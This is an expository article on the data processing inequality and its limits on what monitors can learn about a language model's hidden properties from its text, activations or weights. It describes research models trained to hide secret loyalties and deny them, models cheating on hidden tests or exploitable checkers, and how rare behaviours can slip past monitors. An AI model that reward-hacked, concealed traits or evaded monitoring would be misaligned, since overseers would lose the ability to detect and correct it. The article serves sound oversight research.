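# The data processing inequality and what a monitor can learn about a language model's internal state from its outputs

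## The path from a model's internal state to a monitor

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to measure how much can be learned about one thing from another. Under this theorem, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. For example, a sharpened photograph may be easier to read than the original, but it contains no information about the scene that the original lacked.

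The data processing inequality matters for supervising large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, because supervisors mostly read text but often want to know about the model's internal state. For example, they may want to know whether training left a model with a loyalty that it does not mention. Such a fact is a *hidden property*, and a *monitor* is any person, program or model that judges a hidden property from the material it receives. A monitor can fail because the material lacks the information or because it contains the information in a form the monitor cannot use. The data processing inequality concerns only the first kind of failure.

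### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vectors are the model's *activations*. The *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how each layer computes its update. They are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations and weights together make up the *internal state*.

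After the last layer, the network computes from the vector at the latest token one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 81% and 19% at temperature 0.7. The program then picks one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

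Apart from small numerical differences between machines, the same prompt gives the same activations and the same probabilities every time. The next token is then drawn at random from those probabilities, which discards most of this information. A reader of the text sees which token was chosen but can't tell from that one token whether its probability was 99% or 30%.

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before the answer. The model generates both in the same loop, one token at a time, but not everyone who sees the answer can see the reasoning. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its models' reasoning tokens are not visible through the interface that outside programs use; a customer can pass an encrypted copy back to the model but cannot read it. For two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models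 using the Responses API* explains that users get only a summary of the reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how a company that hosts this model can return the raw reasoning along with the answer.

Five letters are enough for the whole path. S is the hidden property, A the activations of the run (the final scores included), Z the reasoning text, O the answer, and M a summary or filtered version of the text:

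S → A → Z → O → M

The prompt, X, stands beside the line, since most monitors can read it.

### Three kinds of hidden property

Where S belongs on this line and what any probability in the calculation means both depend on the question the monitor is meant to answer.

The property a monitor looks for can be a property of the model's output. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model small programming tasks, each with two of the tests its code had to pass, and withheld a third test. The model could earn its reward by solving the task or by writing code that only produced the right results for the two tests it had seen. Whether the code cheats depends on the code and the task, so the property comes after the answer in their diagram. The prompt leads to the reasoning, the prompt and reasoning lead to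 the answer, and the prompt and answer determine the property. Someone who reads only the reasoning is therefore predicting what the code will do. The probabilities are taken over prompts and over the random draws of one fixed model.

A property of a run concerns a single computation, for instance whether the model settled on its answer before it reasoned. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small open models on questions with two possible answers. They built a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On three of the four kinds of question the probe nearly always scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, where the models generally gained most from reasoning, it scored between 0.69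 and 0.88. The probabilities are again over questions and draws for one fixed model. For a given question, the draws can change the final answer but not the activations before the reasoning.

A model's answer can be "settled" in several senses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an answer that a probe can decode, an answer that the model would give if stopped at that point, and an answer that survives the rest of the reasoning. In its arithmetic experiments, the answer that the model gave when stopped usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, apply a stricter test than a probe's success. They measure the probability of the answer after every reasoning step and look for the point at which a high-confidence answer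 stops changing, which often comes well before the text ends. A monitor could do well on one of these hidden properties and badly on another. The probe of Cox and colleagues shows only that the answer is decodable early. To argue that the decoded direction also affects the outcome, they pushed the activations along that direction, which often flipped the answer.

A property of a model belongs to its weights and persists from run to run. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models further to rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. Within a single model, such a trait is constant, so there is no uncertainty about it for text to reduce, and text carries no information about it in Shannon's sense. The probabilities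 must therefore range over a population of models from which the audited one might have come, as well as over prompts and random draws. The 56 models are such a population. No ready-made population exists for a commercial model, so the probabilities have to express the auditor's own uncertainty about what training may have produced.

### The measures

*Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)* (2015) gives most of these standard definitions, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds the definition of a Markov chain.

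*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about the value of a variable:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four models for each, so an auditor who receives one at random starts with log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, of uncertainty about its behaviour. Entropy also limits how much information text can carry. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, however many numbers were in the activations that produced it.

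*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, on average. It uses the conditional entropy H(S|T), the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once T is known:

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

If a witness reports the toss of a fair coin correctly nine times in ten, the report reduces uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. The measure is symmetric, so learning the toss would reduce uncertainty about the report by the same amount.

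*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(S;T|X) = H(S|X) − H(S|T,X)

If two fair coins are tossed and T records only whether they match, T alone carries no information about the first coin, but it carries one full bit for someone who has seen the second. Background knowledge can therefore make a signal more informative. It can also make the signal redundant, as when the prompt already reveals the property. For a monitor that reads the prompt, the conditional form with the prompt as X is usually the right one.

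*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the average number of extra bits that someone spends by encoding draws from P with a code designed for Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin is 0.53 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.74 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the divergence from the joint distribution of S and T to the one they would have if they were independent.

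*Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between the same two coins is 0.4. This distance determines how well anyone can guess which coin was tossed. If someone picks one of the coins with equal odds, tosses it once and shows the result, the best guesser names the right coin with probability (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in nats, so when the divergence is small, even the best guesser does little better than chance.

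A *Markov chain* S → T → M is a sequence in which M depends on S only through T:

p(s,t,m) = p(s) p(t|s) p(m|t)

One person watches a coin toss (S) and phones the result (T) over a bad line to another, who writes down what they hear (M). The note depends on the toss only through the call, so once T is known, M gives no further information about S, which is written I(S;M|T) = 0. The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains like this.

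The path from S to M is not a Markov chain if the reasoning Z and the answer O are treated as successive stages. The model also computes its answer from the prompt and from its weights, which may hold information that does not appear in the reasoning, so conditioning on Z does not make O independent of A. Treating the reasoning and answer as one stage gives the Markov chain S → A → (Z, O) → M.

### What different monitors see

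Monitors enter this path at different points. The table starts at the far end and works back towards the weights.

| What the monitor sees | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the reasoning, usually with the answer | M, O | Users of o3 and o4-mini, as OpenAI describes |
| Prompt and answer | O | The "output monitor" of Anwar and colleagues |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Z | The "CoT monitor" of Anwar and colleagues |
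| Probabilities of the next token | the last step of A | The answer probabilities that Scalena and colleagues track |
| Activations | A | The probe of Cox and colleagues |
| Weights | everything behind A | Auditors who can modify or retrain the model |

An *output-only monitor* reads text the model produces, whether a summary or a complete chain of thought, but not its activations or weights. An *activation monitor* reads activations as well. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of reading the same run: a probe that reads the activations, a method that interrupts the model and takes its probabilities for each possible answer, and a separate language model that reads only the reasoning so far. Access to the weights gives a monitor the most information, because with the prompt and the full text it can recompute every activation of the run. A summary cannot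 replace the full text here, because the network computed its activations from the original words.

Auditors describe the same scale in terms of access. With *black-box* access they can send inputs and read outputs, and with *white-box* access they can also inspect activations or weights. The term "grey-box" is less settled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or the sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to an investigator who has the logs, the prompts and the record of the model's tool calls, but no weights. An audit described only as grey-box may therefore not have examined any activations.

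How much a monitor can learn depends on the amount of text it sees as well as the kind. Sheshadri and colleagues let an investigating agent read summaries of 50 test conversations with a model and open the full transcripts. The agent could also hold new conversations with the model, unlike a monitor that must judge a single transcript someone else chose.

Casper and colleagues also describe *outside-the-box* access, which is not on the path from internal state to monitor. It covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who finds a suspicious document in the training data learns something about the model without examining its activations or the text it produces, so a limit on how much information that text carries does not limit what the auditor can learn.

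## The inequality, its proof and its conditions

Let T be the text that a model produces, reasoning and answer together, and let M be what a summariser or filter makes of that text. If M depends on the hidden property S only through T, so that S → T → M is a Markov chain, then M carries no more information about S than T does:

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;T)

The inequality holds however sophisticated the summariser is, and whether it is deterministic or randomised. It also applies to the monitor's verdict, because the monitor produces that verdict by processing what it read.

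Suppose an auditor receives a model that has a secret loyalty with probability one half, and let S be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The model's text indicates the wrong value of S 10% of the time. A summariser then reports the opposite of what the text indicates 20% of the time, whatever S is. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, call a stage that flips a bit with a fixed probability δ a binary symmetric channel. If the input is a fair bit, the output carries 1 − h(δ) bits of information about it, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

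The text therefore carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits about the loyalty. The summary is wrong when exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the summary carries 1 − h(0.26) = 0.173 bits. An ideal monitor, one that knows all these probabilities and has unlimited computing power, errs 10% of the time with the text and 26% of the time with the summary.

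### The proof

The proof rests on the chain rule for mutual information. What two signals carry about S together equals what one of them carries plus what the other adds for someone who has already seen the first. The rule comes straight from the definitions, by subtracting and adding H(S|T):

I(S;T,M) = H(S) − H(S|T,M) = [H(S) − H(S|T)] + [H(S|T) − H(S|T,M)]

The first bracket is I(S;T) and the second is I(S;M|T). Since the signals can come in either order, the same quantity has two expansions:

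I(S;T,M) = I(S;T) + I(S;M|T)

I(S;T,M) = I(S;M) + I(S;T|M)

Since S → T → M is a Markov chain, I(S;M|T) is 0, and setting the two expansions equal leaves

I(S;T) = I(S;M) + I(S;T|M)

Conditional mutual information is an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are never negative, so the inequality follows. The last line also shows that the loss is exactly I(S;T|M), the information about S that the text would still give someone who had read the summary. In the example, the loss is 0.531 − 0.173 = 0.358 bits.

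Xie's *Lecture 4* shows that a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain. The same proof therefore gives a second bound, I(S;M) ≤ I(T;M). The summary carries 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits about what the text shows, so it could not carry more than 0.278 bits about the loyalty even if the text were always right. Each stage of the path sets an upper limit on I(S;M), which cannot exceed the smallest of these limits.

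### When processing loses nothing

The two sides are equal exactly when I(S;T|M) = 0, that is, when the text has nothing to add to the summary. Statisticians then call M a *sufficient statistic* of T for S. An equivalent definition is that someone who has M, but does not know S, could generate a fresh text with the right probabilities. If M is a fixed function of the text, R. A. Fisher's factorisation theorem gives a way to check this: M is sufficient when the probability of each text splits into two factors,

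p(t|s) = g(s, M(t)) · k(t)

so that S affects the text only through M. Xie's example is a bent coin that someone tosses many times to estimate its bias. The number of heads is sufficient, because once that number is known, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias. A summary can thus throw away most of a record and lose nothing.

Whether a summary of the output loses information about S depends on what S is. A summary that keeps a program and drops its comments is sufficient for whether the program runs, but it may lose all the information about why the model wrote the program that way.

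The probabilities an observation gives to each hypothesis, starting from equal odds, are always a sufficient statistic. Blackwell (1951) proved in *Comparison of Experiments* that replacing the observation with these probabilities makes no decision problem harder. A monitor that reports the exact probability of loyalty therefore keeps all the information its observation contained about loyalty. A monitor that reports only yes or no usually loses some of it, because a 51% and a 99% probability of disloyalty both become a yes.

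### A known prompt, and a comparison of two models

Summarisers often read the prompt as well as the text, and this can break the chain S → T → M. Suppose S is whether a coding agent deleted some logs, with both possibilities equally likely. Users ask "Did you delete the logs?" and "Did you keep the logs?" equally often, and the agent truthfully replies "yes" or "no". The reply alone carries no information about S. A summariser that has seen the question can write "the agent deleted the logs", which carries one bit. The summary carries more information about S than the text does because the summariser also used the prompt.

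Conditioning on the prompt X restores the inequality. If, for each prompt, the summary depends on S only through the text, then

I(S;M|X) ≤ I(S;T|X)

The proof is the earlier one, applied to each prompt separately and then averaged over prompts. Someone who knows the question already gets the full bit from the agent's "yes", so the summary adds no information.

Another version compares two probability distributions and needs no probability for S at all. Let P be the distribution of texts from a model with the loyalty and Q the distribution from a model without it. The same summariser processes both. Then

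D(P_M‖Q_M) ≤ D(P_T‖Q_T)

The proof again uses a chain rule, this time for divergence, to expand one quantity in two ways. The divergence between the joint distributions of text and summary equals D(P_T‖Q_T), because the summariser processes a given text the same way whichever model wrote it. It also equals D(P_M‖Q_M) plus a nonnegative term. Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook derives the inequality for mutual information from the one for divergence, by comparing the distribution of texts at each value of S with the distribution over all values.

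The divergence version helps with commercial models, because an auditor can ask how well the text separates one specified suspect model from one specified clean model without deciding how probable either is. Total variation distance obeys the same rule, and in the example every measure falls together:

| | Text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Best error rate | 10% | 26% |
| Mutual information with S | 0.531 bits | 0.173 bits |
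| Divergence between loyal and clean model | 2.54 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Total variation between loyal and clean model | 0.80 | 0.48 |

### From missing bits to wrong decisions

*Fano's inequality* turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Suppose S has k possible values and a monitor guesses one of them from M, with probability Pₑ of being wrong. Then

H(S|M) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(k − 1)

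The left side is the uncertainty that remains after reading M. The right side is the most uncertainty that can remain when the guess is wrong with probability Pₑ. The h(Pₑ) term covers whether the guess is right, and the log₂(k − 1) term covers which of the other values is correct when it is wrong. With two values, the second term is zero. The summary leaves 1 − 0.173 = 0.827 bits of uncertainty, so h(Pₑ) must be at least 0.827 and Pₑ must be at least 26%, which is the error rate of the monitor in the example.

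The auditor needs more information when there are more hypotheses to choose between. Suppose an auditor has to identify which of the 14 behaviours one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models has. If everything the auditor sees carries a total of 1 bit of information about the behaviour, the auditor will be wrong at least 49% of the time. Being right 80% of the time requires at least 2.35 bits.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses a simpler form, Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ k, where I is the information in bits that the guess carries about S. I depends on the guessing method, but the data processing inequality allows it to be replaced by the information the data carry about S, so the result holds for every method. The simpler form is only slightly weaker when k is large. For 14 behaviours and 1 bit of information,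 it gives a minimum error of 47% instead of 49%. For a fair bit it gives a negative number, which sets no limit on the error.

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on a monitor's error rate, but the monitor may not be able to reach it. A summary that states S correctly 17.3% of the time and is otherwise blank carries the same 0.173 bits as the noisy summary in the example, but a reader who must guess at every blank errs 41% of the time. This reader is certain of S whenever the summary is not blank, while the reader of the noisy summary is never certain. The number of bits therefore does not determine which of two signals is more useful. An auditor who may act only when certain, for example, is better off with the mostly blank summary.

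Within a Markov chain, a theorem by David Blackwell settles the question. *Garbling* a signal means passing it through a further stage, possibly a random one, that has no other access to S. The summary in the example is a garbling of the text. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that one signal is a garbling of a second exactly when every decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any losses, does at least as well with the second.

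One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove, because someone who has the text can run the summariser on it and then follow whatever rule they would have followed with the summary. (This assumes that they have the computing power to do so, and monitors with limited computing power can gain from processing that adds no information.) The converse is harder, and Blackwell proved it in 1951 only for two hypotheses, leaving the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. For the finite case, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short geometric argument. If one signal is not a garbling of another, a plane separates what the two allow a decision-maker to achieve, and the direction of that plane defines a decision problem in which the first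 signal is more useful.

Blackwell's theorem also covers decisions in which one kind of error is worse than another, a difference that an average error rate hides. Suppose that releasing a loyal model incurs a loss of 5 and blocking a clean one incurs a loss of 1. With no evidence, the best policy is to block every model, for an average loss of 0.5. An auditor who reads the text releases the models whose text looks clean and blocks the rest, for an average loss of 0.3. For an auditor who reads only the summary, a model whose summary looks clean still has a 26% chance of being loyal. Releasing it incurs an average loss of 1.3 and blocking it 0.74, so this auditor blocks every model and does no better than with no evidence, even though the summary carries 0.173 bits.

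### How much a noisy stage must remove

The data processing inequality permits a stage to lose nothing. For many noisy stages a stronger statement holds, a *strong data processing inequality*:

I(S;M) ≤ η · I(S;T)

The contraction factor η is the largest fraction of information about anything upstream that can survive the stage from T to M. It depends on that stage and not on S. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, trace the main result to Ahlswede and Gács and give the factor for a stage that flips a bit with probability δ as (1 − 2δ)². For the summariser this is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, so the summary can carry at most 0.36 × 0.531 = 0.191 bits. It actually carries 0.173 bits, or 33% of the text's information. The fraction would approach 36% only if the text revealed very little about S.

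Reading the chain backwards gives a tighter bound. The stage between text and loyalty flips a bit 10% of the time, so its factor is 0.64 and the bound is 0.64 × 0.278 = 0.178 bits. The two stages' factors multiply to 0.23. *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) proves the maximum information two bits can share for a given contraction factor. A fair bit and its noisy copy reach this maximum when errors are equally likely in both directions. Any other dependent pair of bits with a factor of 0.23, such as a rare loyalty or a summariser that errs more often in one direction, shares less than 0.173 bits.

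This kind of bound is much weaker for real summarisers. The contraction factor is never larger than Dobrushin's coefficient, which is the greatest total variation distance between the distributions of summaries for any two possible texts. For a single flipped bit, there are only two possible texts and the coefficient is 0.6. A language model that summarises prose, however, will practically never produce the same summary for a text about tax law and one about cooking, so its coefficient is 1 or extremely close to it. Its contraction factor is too, because it can reliably pass on at least one bit. The strong inequality therefore cannot guarantee more than a tiny loss in general. To show that the summariser loses information about a particular loyalty, one has to look at how it treats the texts that reveal that loyalty.

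### Repeated observation

An auditor who can run the model many times can overcome a noisy stage. Suppose the auditor collects 25 texts from separate runs and one summary of each, and that all the errors are independent. Each summary is wrong 26% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 are wrong:

Σ C(25,j) · 0.26ʲ · 0.74²⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.0049

The vote is wrong about 0.5% of the time and carries about 0.96 bits about the loyalty, more than five times as much as one summary. The theorem still holds because the limit is now the information in all 25 texts together. A monitor that read those texts directly and took a vote would be wrong about twice in ten million votes. More generally, Blackwell proved that if one signal is a garbling of another, then n independent copies of the ungarbled signal are at least as good as n copies of the garbled one.

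The vote itself discards information, because the exact count from 25 equally reliable summaries is a sufficient statistic and the majority is not. After a result of 13 to 12, the auditor should be only 74% confident, the same as after a single summary, whereas a result of 25 to 0 leaves practically no doubt.

Scarlett and Cevher show that if observations are independent given S, the information they carry together about S is at most the sum of what each carries alone. Combined with Fano's inequality, this gives a minimum number of summaries for a given error rate. An error rate of 0.5% requires at least 0.955 bits, which takes at least six summaries at 0.173 bits each. No rule achieves that error rate with fewer than 25 summaries, so the bound is correct but loose. The same sum shows that repetition doesn't help if a summariser flips the bit half the time, because each summary carries 0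 bits and so does any number of them together.

Independence matters as much as the number of observations. If the auditor instead takes 25 summaries of one text, the vote recovers what that text shows with an error rate of only 0.04%. But the text itself is wrong 10% of the time, so the auditor's overall error rate is still 10.03%. Polyanskiy and Wu's 2015 work on networks of noisy stages gives a bound for two summaries of one text. It treats each summary as a route that is open with probability 0.36. At least one of the two is open with probability 1 − 0.64² = 0.59, so together they can carry at most 59% of the text's information, or 0.314 bits. The true figure is 0.270 bits. As summaries are added, the bound rises towards the text's full 0.531 bits but never exceeds it.

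Separate runs can share errors too. If training has taught a model to deny its loyalty, as Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to do, the denial may appear in every conversation. Suppose that such a habit makes all the texts misleading in 10% of models, and that the texts are otherwise accurate. The error rate then cannot fall below 10%, however many runs the auditor collects, because every text from an affected model repeats the same error.

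Repetition also requires S to stay the same between runs. A loyalty in the weights stays the same, and so does a property of the activations before the reasoning starts, if the auditor uses the same prompt each time. If S is whether one particular answer contains a concealed mistake, it can change, because each run produces a new answer that may contain no mistake or a different one.

### Other routes to the hidden property

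All of these limits apply to what reaches the monitor through the text. A monitor with another source of information, W, has in total

I(S;M,W) = I(S;W) + I(S;M|W)

The data processing inequality still limits the last term to at most I(S;T|W), as long as the summariser does not use W, but it places no limit on I(S;W). Suppose an auditor with outside-the-box access finds a training document that indicates the loyalty correctly 95% of the time. The document carries 0.714 bits about the loyalty, more than the 0.531 bits in the text. An auditor with the document and the poor summary therefore knows more about the loyalty than an ideal reader of the full text.

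Other outputs of the same model are another such route, and so is a summary of hidden reasoning shown to a user who would otherwise see only the answer. The summary is a processed version of the reasoning, not of the answer, so it can add a great deal to what the answer reveals, but it can't reveal more than the reasoning and the answer together.

Access to the weights changes the picture most, because a monitor that has the weights, θ, and the complete record of tokens, Y, can recompute the activations, A = f(θ,Y). For this monitor the relevant chain is

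S → (θ,Y) → A

This monitor has the weights θ and the text Y, from which the activations A are computed, so I(S;A) ≤ I(S;θ,Y). If the loyalty in the example could be read perfectly from the activations, the monitor would have the full bit, while a reader of the text alone has 0.531 bits. The loss of information between activations and text therefore affects only monitors without the weights, such as the customers of a closed model, but its developer can avoid it.

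The recomputation needs the exact version of the weights and every token that entered the network, including hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and the results of tool calls. If any of these are missing, information about the run may be permanently lost. If S is instead a property of the model itself, determined by the weights θ, then H(S|θ) = 0. A monitor with the weights then has all the information about S before it reads any text, although it may still be unable to extract S from billions of parameters.

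Choosing the prompts can also give an auditor more information without violating the theorem, because it changes the text that the model produces. Suppose that the loyalty affects only answers to political questions, which make up a tenth of ordinary prompts, and that those answers reveal S with a 10% error rate while all others reveal nothing about it. A monitor that reads one ordinary conversation at random gets 0.053 bits on average, and an auditor who asks a political question gets 0.531 bits. For each prompt, the summary still carries no more information about S than the text does.

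*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that processing before a noisy stage can help, unlike processing after it. For example, an auditor could ask the model to give its answer three times in one text. If the summariser flips each statement independently and the auditor takes the majority, the final error rate falls from 26% to 18%. It stays above the text's own error rate of 10% because all three statements repeat any error in the text.

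The inequality still applies when an auditor picks each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The choice of prompt adds no information about S, because it depends only on what the auditor has already seen. By the chain rule, the information about S in the whole conversation is therefore the sum of what each answer adds to the conversation before it. If the model behaves the same with or without the loyalty on every prompt the auditor tries, each answer adds zero information, so a rarely triggered behaviour can go undetected through a long series of tests.

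## Bounds on what reasoning text can add, and a test of them

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can raise an alarm before the model answers, but it has to predict what the answer will be like. Anwar and colleagues derive limits on how much accuracy an ideal monitor can gain from the reasoning. They also train models with a reward that estimates one of the quantities in those limits.

In their diagram, the hidden property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, comes after the output. It therefore has the letter Y here instead of S:

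X → Z,  (X, Z) → O,  (X, O) → Y

The ideal monitor of reasoning knows how probable each output is after each reasoning text, π(o|x,z), and how probable the property is for each output, g(y|x,o). It combines them:

p(y|x,z) = Σ π(o|x,z) · g(y|x,o), summed over outputs o

It then gives the most probable verdict. If 70% of the programs that could follow a certain plan would cheat, the verdict is "cheating", which is right 70% of the time.

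Some prompts already show what the model is likely to do, so Anwar and colleagues subtract the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt and call the difference the *uplift*, δ. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on what AI developers should publish, asks for figures on both uplift and detection.

### The limit on uplift

Uplift is never negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore the reasoning. For the upper limit, take one prompt and one reasoning text. The probability of the best verdict can rise by no more than the sum of all the changes in probability that the reasoning causes:

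max p(y|x,z) − max p(y|x) ≤ Σ |p(y|x,z) − p(y|x)| ≤ √(2D)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in nats, between the monitor's probabilities with and without the reasoning, and the second step is Pinsker's inequality. The last step is to average over prompts and reasoning texts. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average of D is I(Y;Z|X). Therefore

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

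If the reasoning carries no information about the property beyond what the prompt reveals, the uplift is zero. Otherwise the limit is loose. It is 10 percentage points when the reasoning adds only 0.005 nats, and from 0.5 nats it is at least 100 points, which rules out nothing. For a yes-or-no property, an ideal reader of the prompt is right at least half the time, so the uplift can't exceed 50 points, and the limit stops being useful at 0.125 nats, where it reaches that value.

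The published limit is twice as large as it needs to be. The probability of a single verdict can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is half the sum in the derivation, so the limit tightens to √(I/2). This version is almost exact for weak signals. Suppose that cheating has a 50% probability given the prompt, and that the reasoning points to the right verdict 55% of the time. The reasoning then carries 0.005 nats, and the uplift is 5 points, which matches the halved limit. In the earlier example, the text with a 10% error rate carries 0.368 nats. Its true uplift is 40 points, compared with a halved limit of 43 and a published limit of 86.

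However, reasoning text can be informative without providing uplift. Suppose one program in 20 cheats. A tenth of the reasoning texts look suspicious, and 40% of the programs that follow them cheat, compared with about 1% of the rest. The reasoning provides 0.11 bits of information about cheating, but the uplift is zero because "not cheating" is still the more likely answer for every text. The information is useful to someone for whom a missed cheat is five times as bad as a false alarm, because they would block the programs that follow suspicious texts.

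Anwar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to calculate that predicting an evenly balanced yes-or-no property with 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits of information about it, and that 99% accuracy requires at least 0.919 bits.

### Why a link between reasoning and answer is not enough

People often ask whether a model's reasoning has anything to do with its answer. The amount of information that the reasoning carries about the output, given the prompt, is I(O;Z|X), and it splits into two parts:

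I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The proof expands I(O,Y;Z|X) in both orders, like the proof of the data processing inequality. Since Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the reasoning adds no information about Y once both are known, so I(Y;Z|O,X) is zero and the equation follows. The first term, I(Y;Z|X), is the information that matters to the monitor, and the second, I(O;Z|X,Y), is everything else the reasoning reveals about the output.

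Uplift therefore requires the reasoning to carry information about the output, but that information may be irrelevant to what the monitor is checking for. Suppose a program uses either a loop or recursion, with equal probability, and independently cheats with probability one half. If the reasoning contains only the choice of technique, it carries one bit of information about the output and none about whether the program cheats.

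The link can also exist when the reasoning did not influence the answer. Anwar and colleagues note that text justifying an answer the model had already chosen can create this link, and so can text that copies part of the answer. Such text may be as useful for predicting a property of the output as reasoning the model used to reach its answer.

### What the output and the activations add

Under this diagram, an ideal reader of the output is never less accurate than an ideal reader of the reasoning. The output and prompt determine the probability of Y, and the reader of the reasoning has to average over all the outputs that might follow. Anwar and colleagues bound the difference in the same way as the uplift:

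0 ≤ accuracy from output − accuracy from reasoning ≤ √(2 · I(Y;O|X,Z))

The difference is large only if the reasoning leaves the output open and the property depends on how the model fills it in. In one of their examples, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a later choice about how to pass a large matrix. A coarser property, such as whether the answer will contain any code, is usually clear from the plan. (Real monitors can find reasoning easier to judge than output, but that is a matter of limited computing power.)

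To cover activations, Anwar and colleagues divide the reasoning into its text, Z_T, and the activations behind it, Z_L. An ideal monitor that already has the prompt and the text can gain at most this much more accuracy from the activations:

0 ≤ further gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z_L|X,Z_T))

The derivation is the one for uplift, with the prompt and text together taking the place of the prompt.

In an ordinary language model, this limit is practically zero. In practice, the weights and the text determine the activations, although the diagram allows the activations to vary at random when the prompt and text are fixed. An ideal monitor therefore can't learn anything new about the output from them. If a probe on those activations predicts the output better than a reader of the same complete text, the reader either didn't use available information or lacked knowledge of the model.

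### Properties of the model

The advantage of the output depends on the property being a property of the output. If the hidden property S belongs to the model and affects the output only through the reasoning, then S → Z → O is a Markov chain for each prompt, and the data processing inequality gives the opposite order:

I(S;O|X) ≤ I(S;Z|X)

Suppose a model with a secret loyalty to one country compares two trade policies. Its reasoning may mention that country's interests while its answer looks balanced. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such cases. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for their final answers and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may show signs of an intention to misbehave, even if training penalises those signs in answers.

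In practice, the weights also affect the answer directly, so neither the reasoning nor the answer is guaranteed to reveal more about a property of the model. An ideal monitor that reads both does at least as well as one that reads either alone.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram may not apply when the monitor's target is the computation or the model itself, such as the model's awareness of its own situation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, divides tests of monitoring into intervention, process and outcome-property evaluations. The diagram most naturally fits outcome-property evaluations.

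### Training with an information reward

Anwar and colleagues then ask whether training can keep reasoning informative when it also rewards the model for deceiving a monitor. They set up three tasks in which a model can earn its reward by cheating:

- MBPP is the programming task already described, with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model first saw examples of cheating code, so that it would try both approaches.
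- BigMath consists of hard mathematics questions. The automatic checker also accepts any negative number, and the instructions to the model hint at this.
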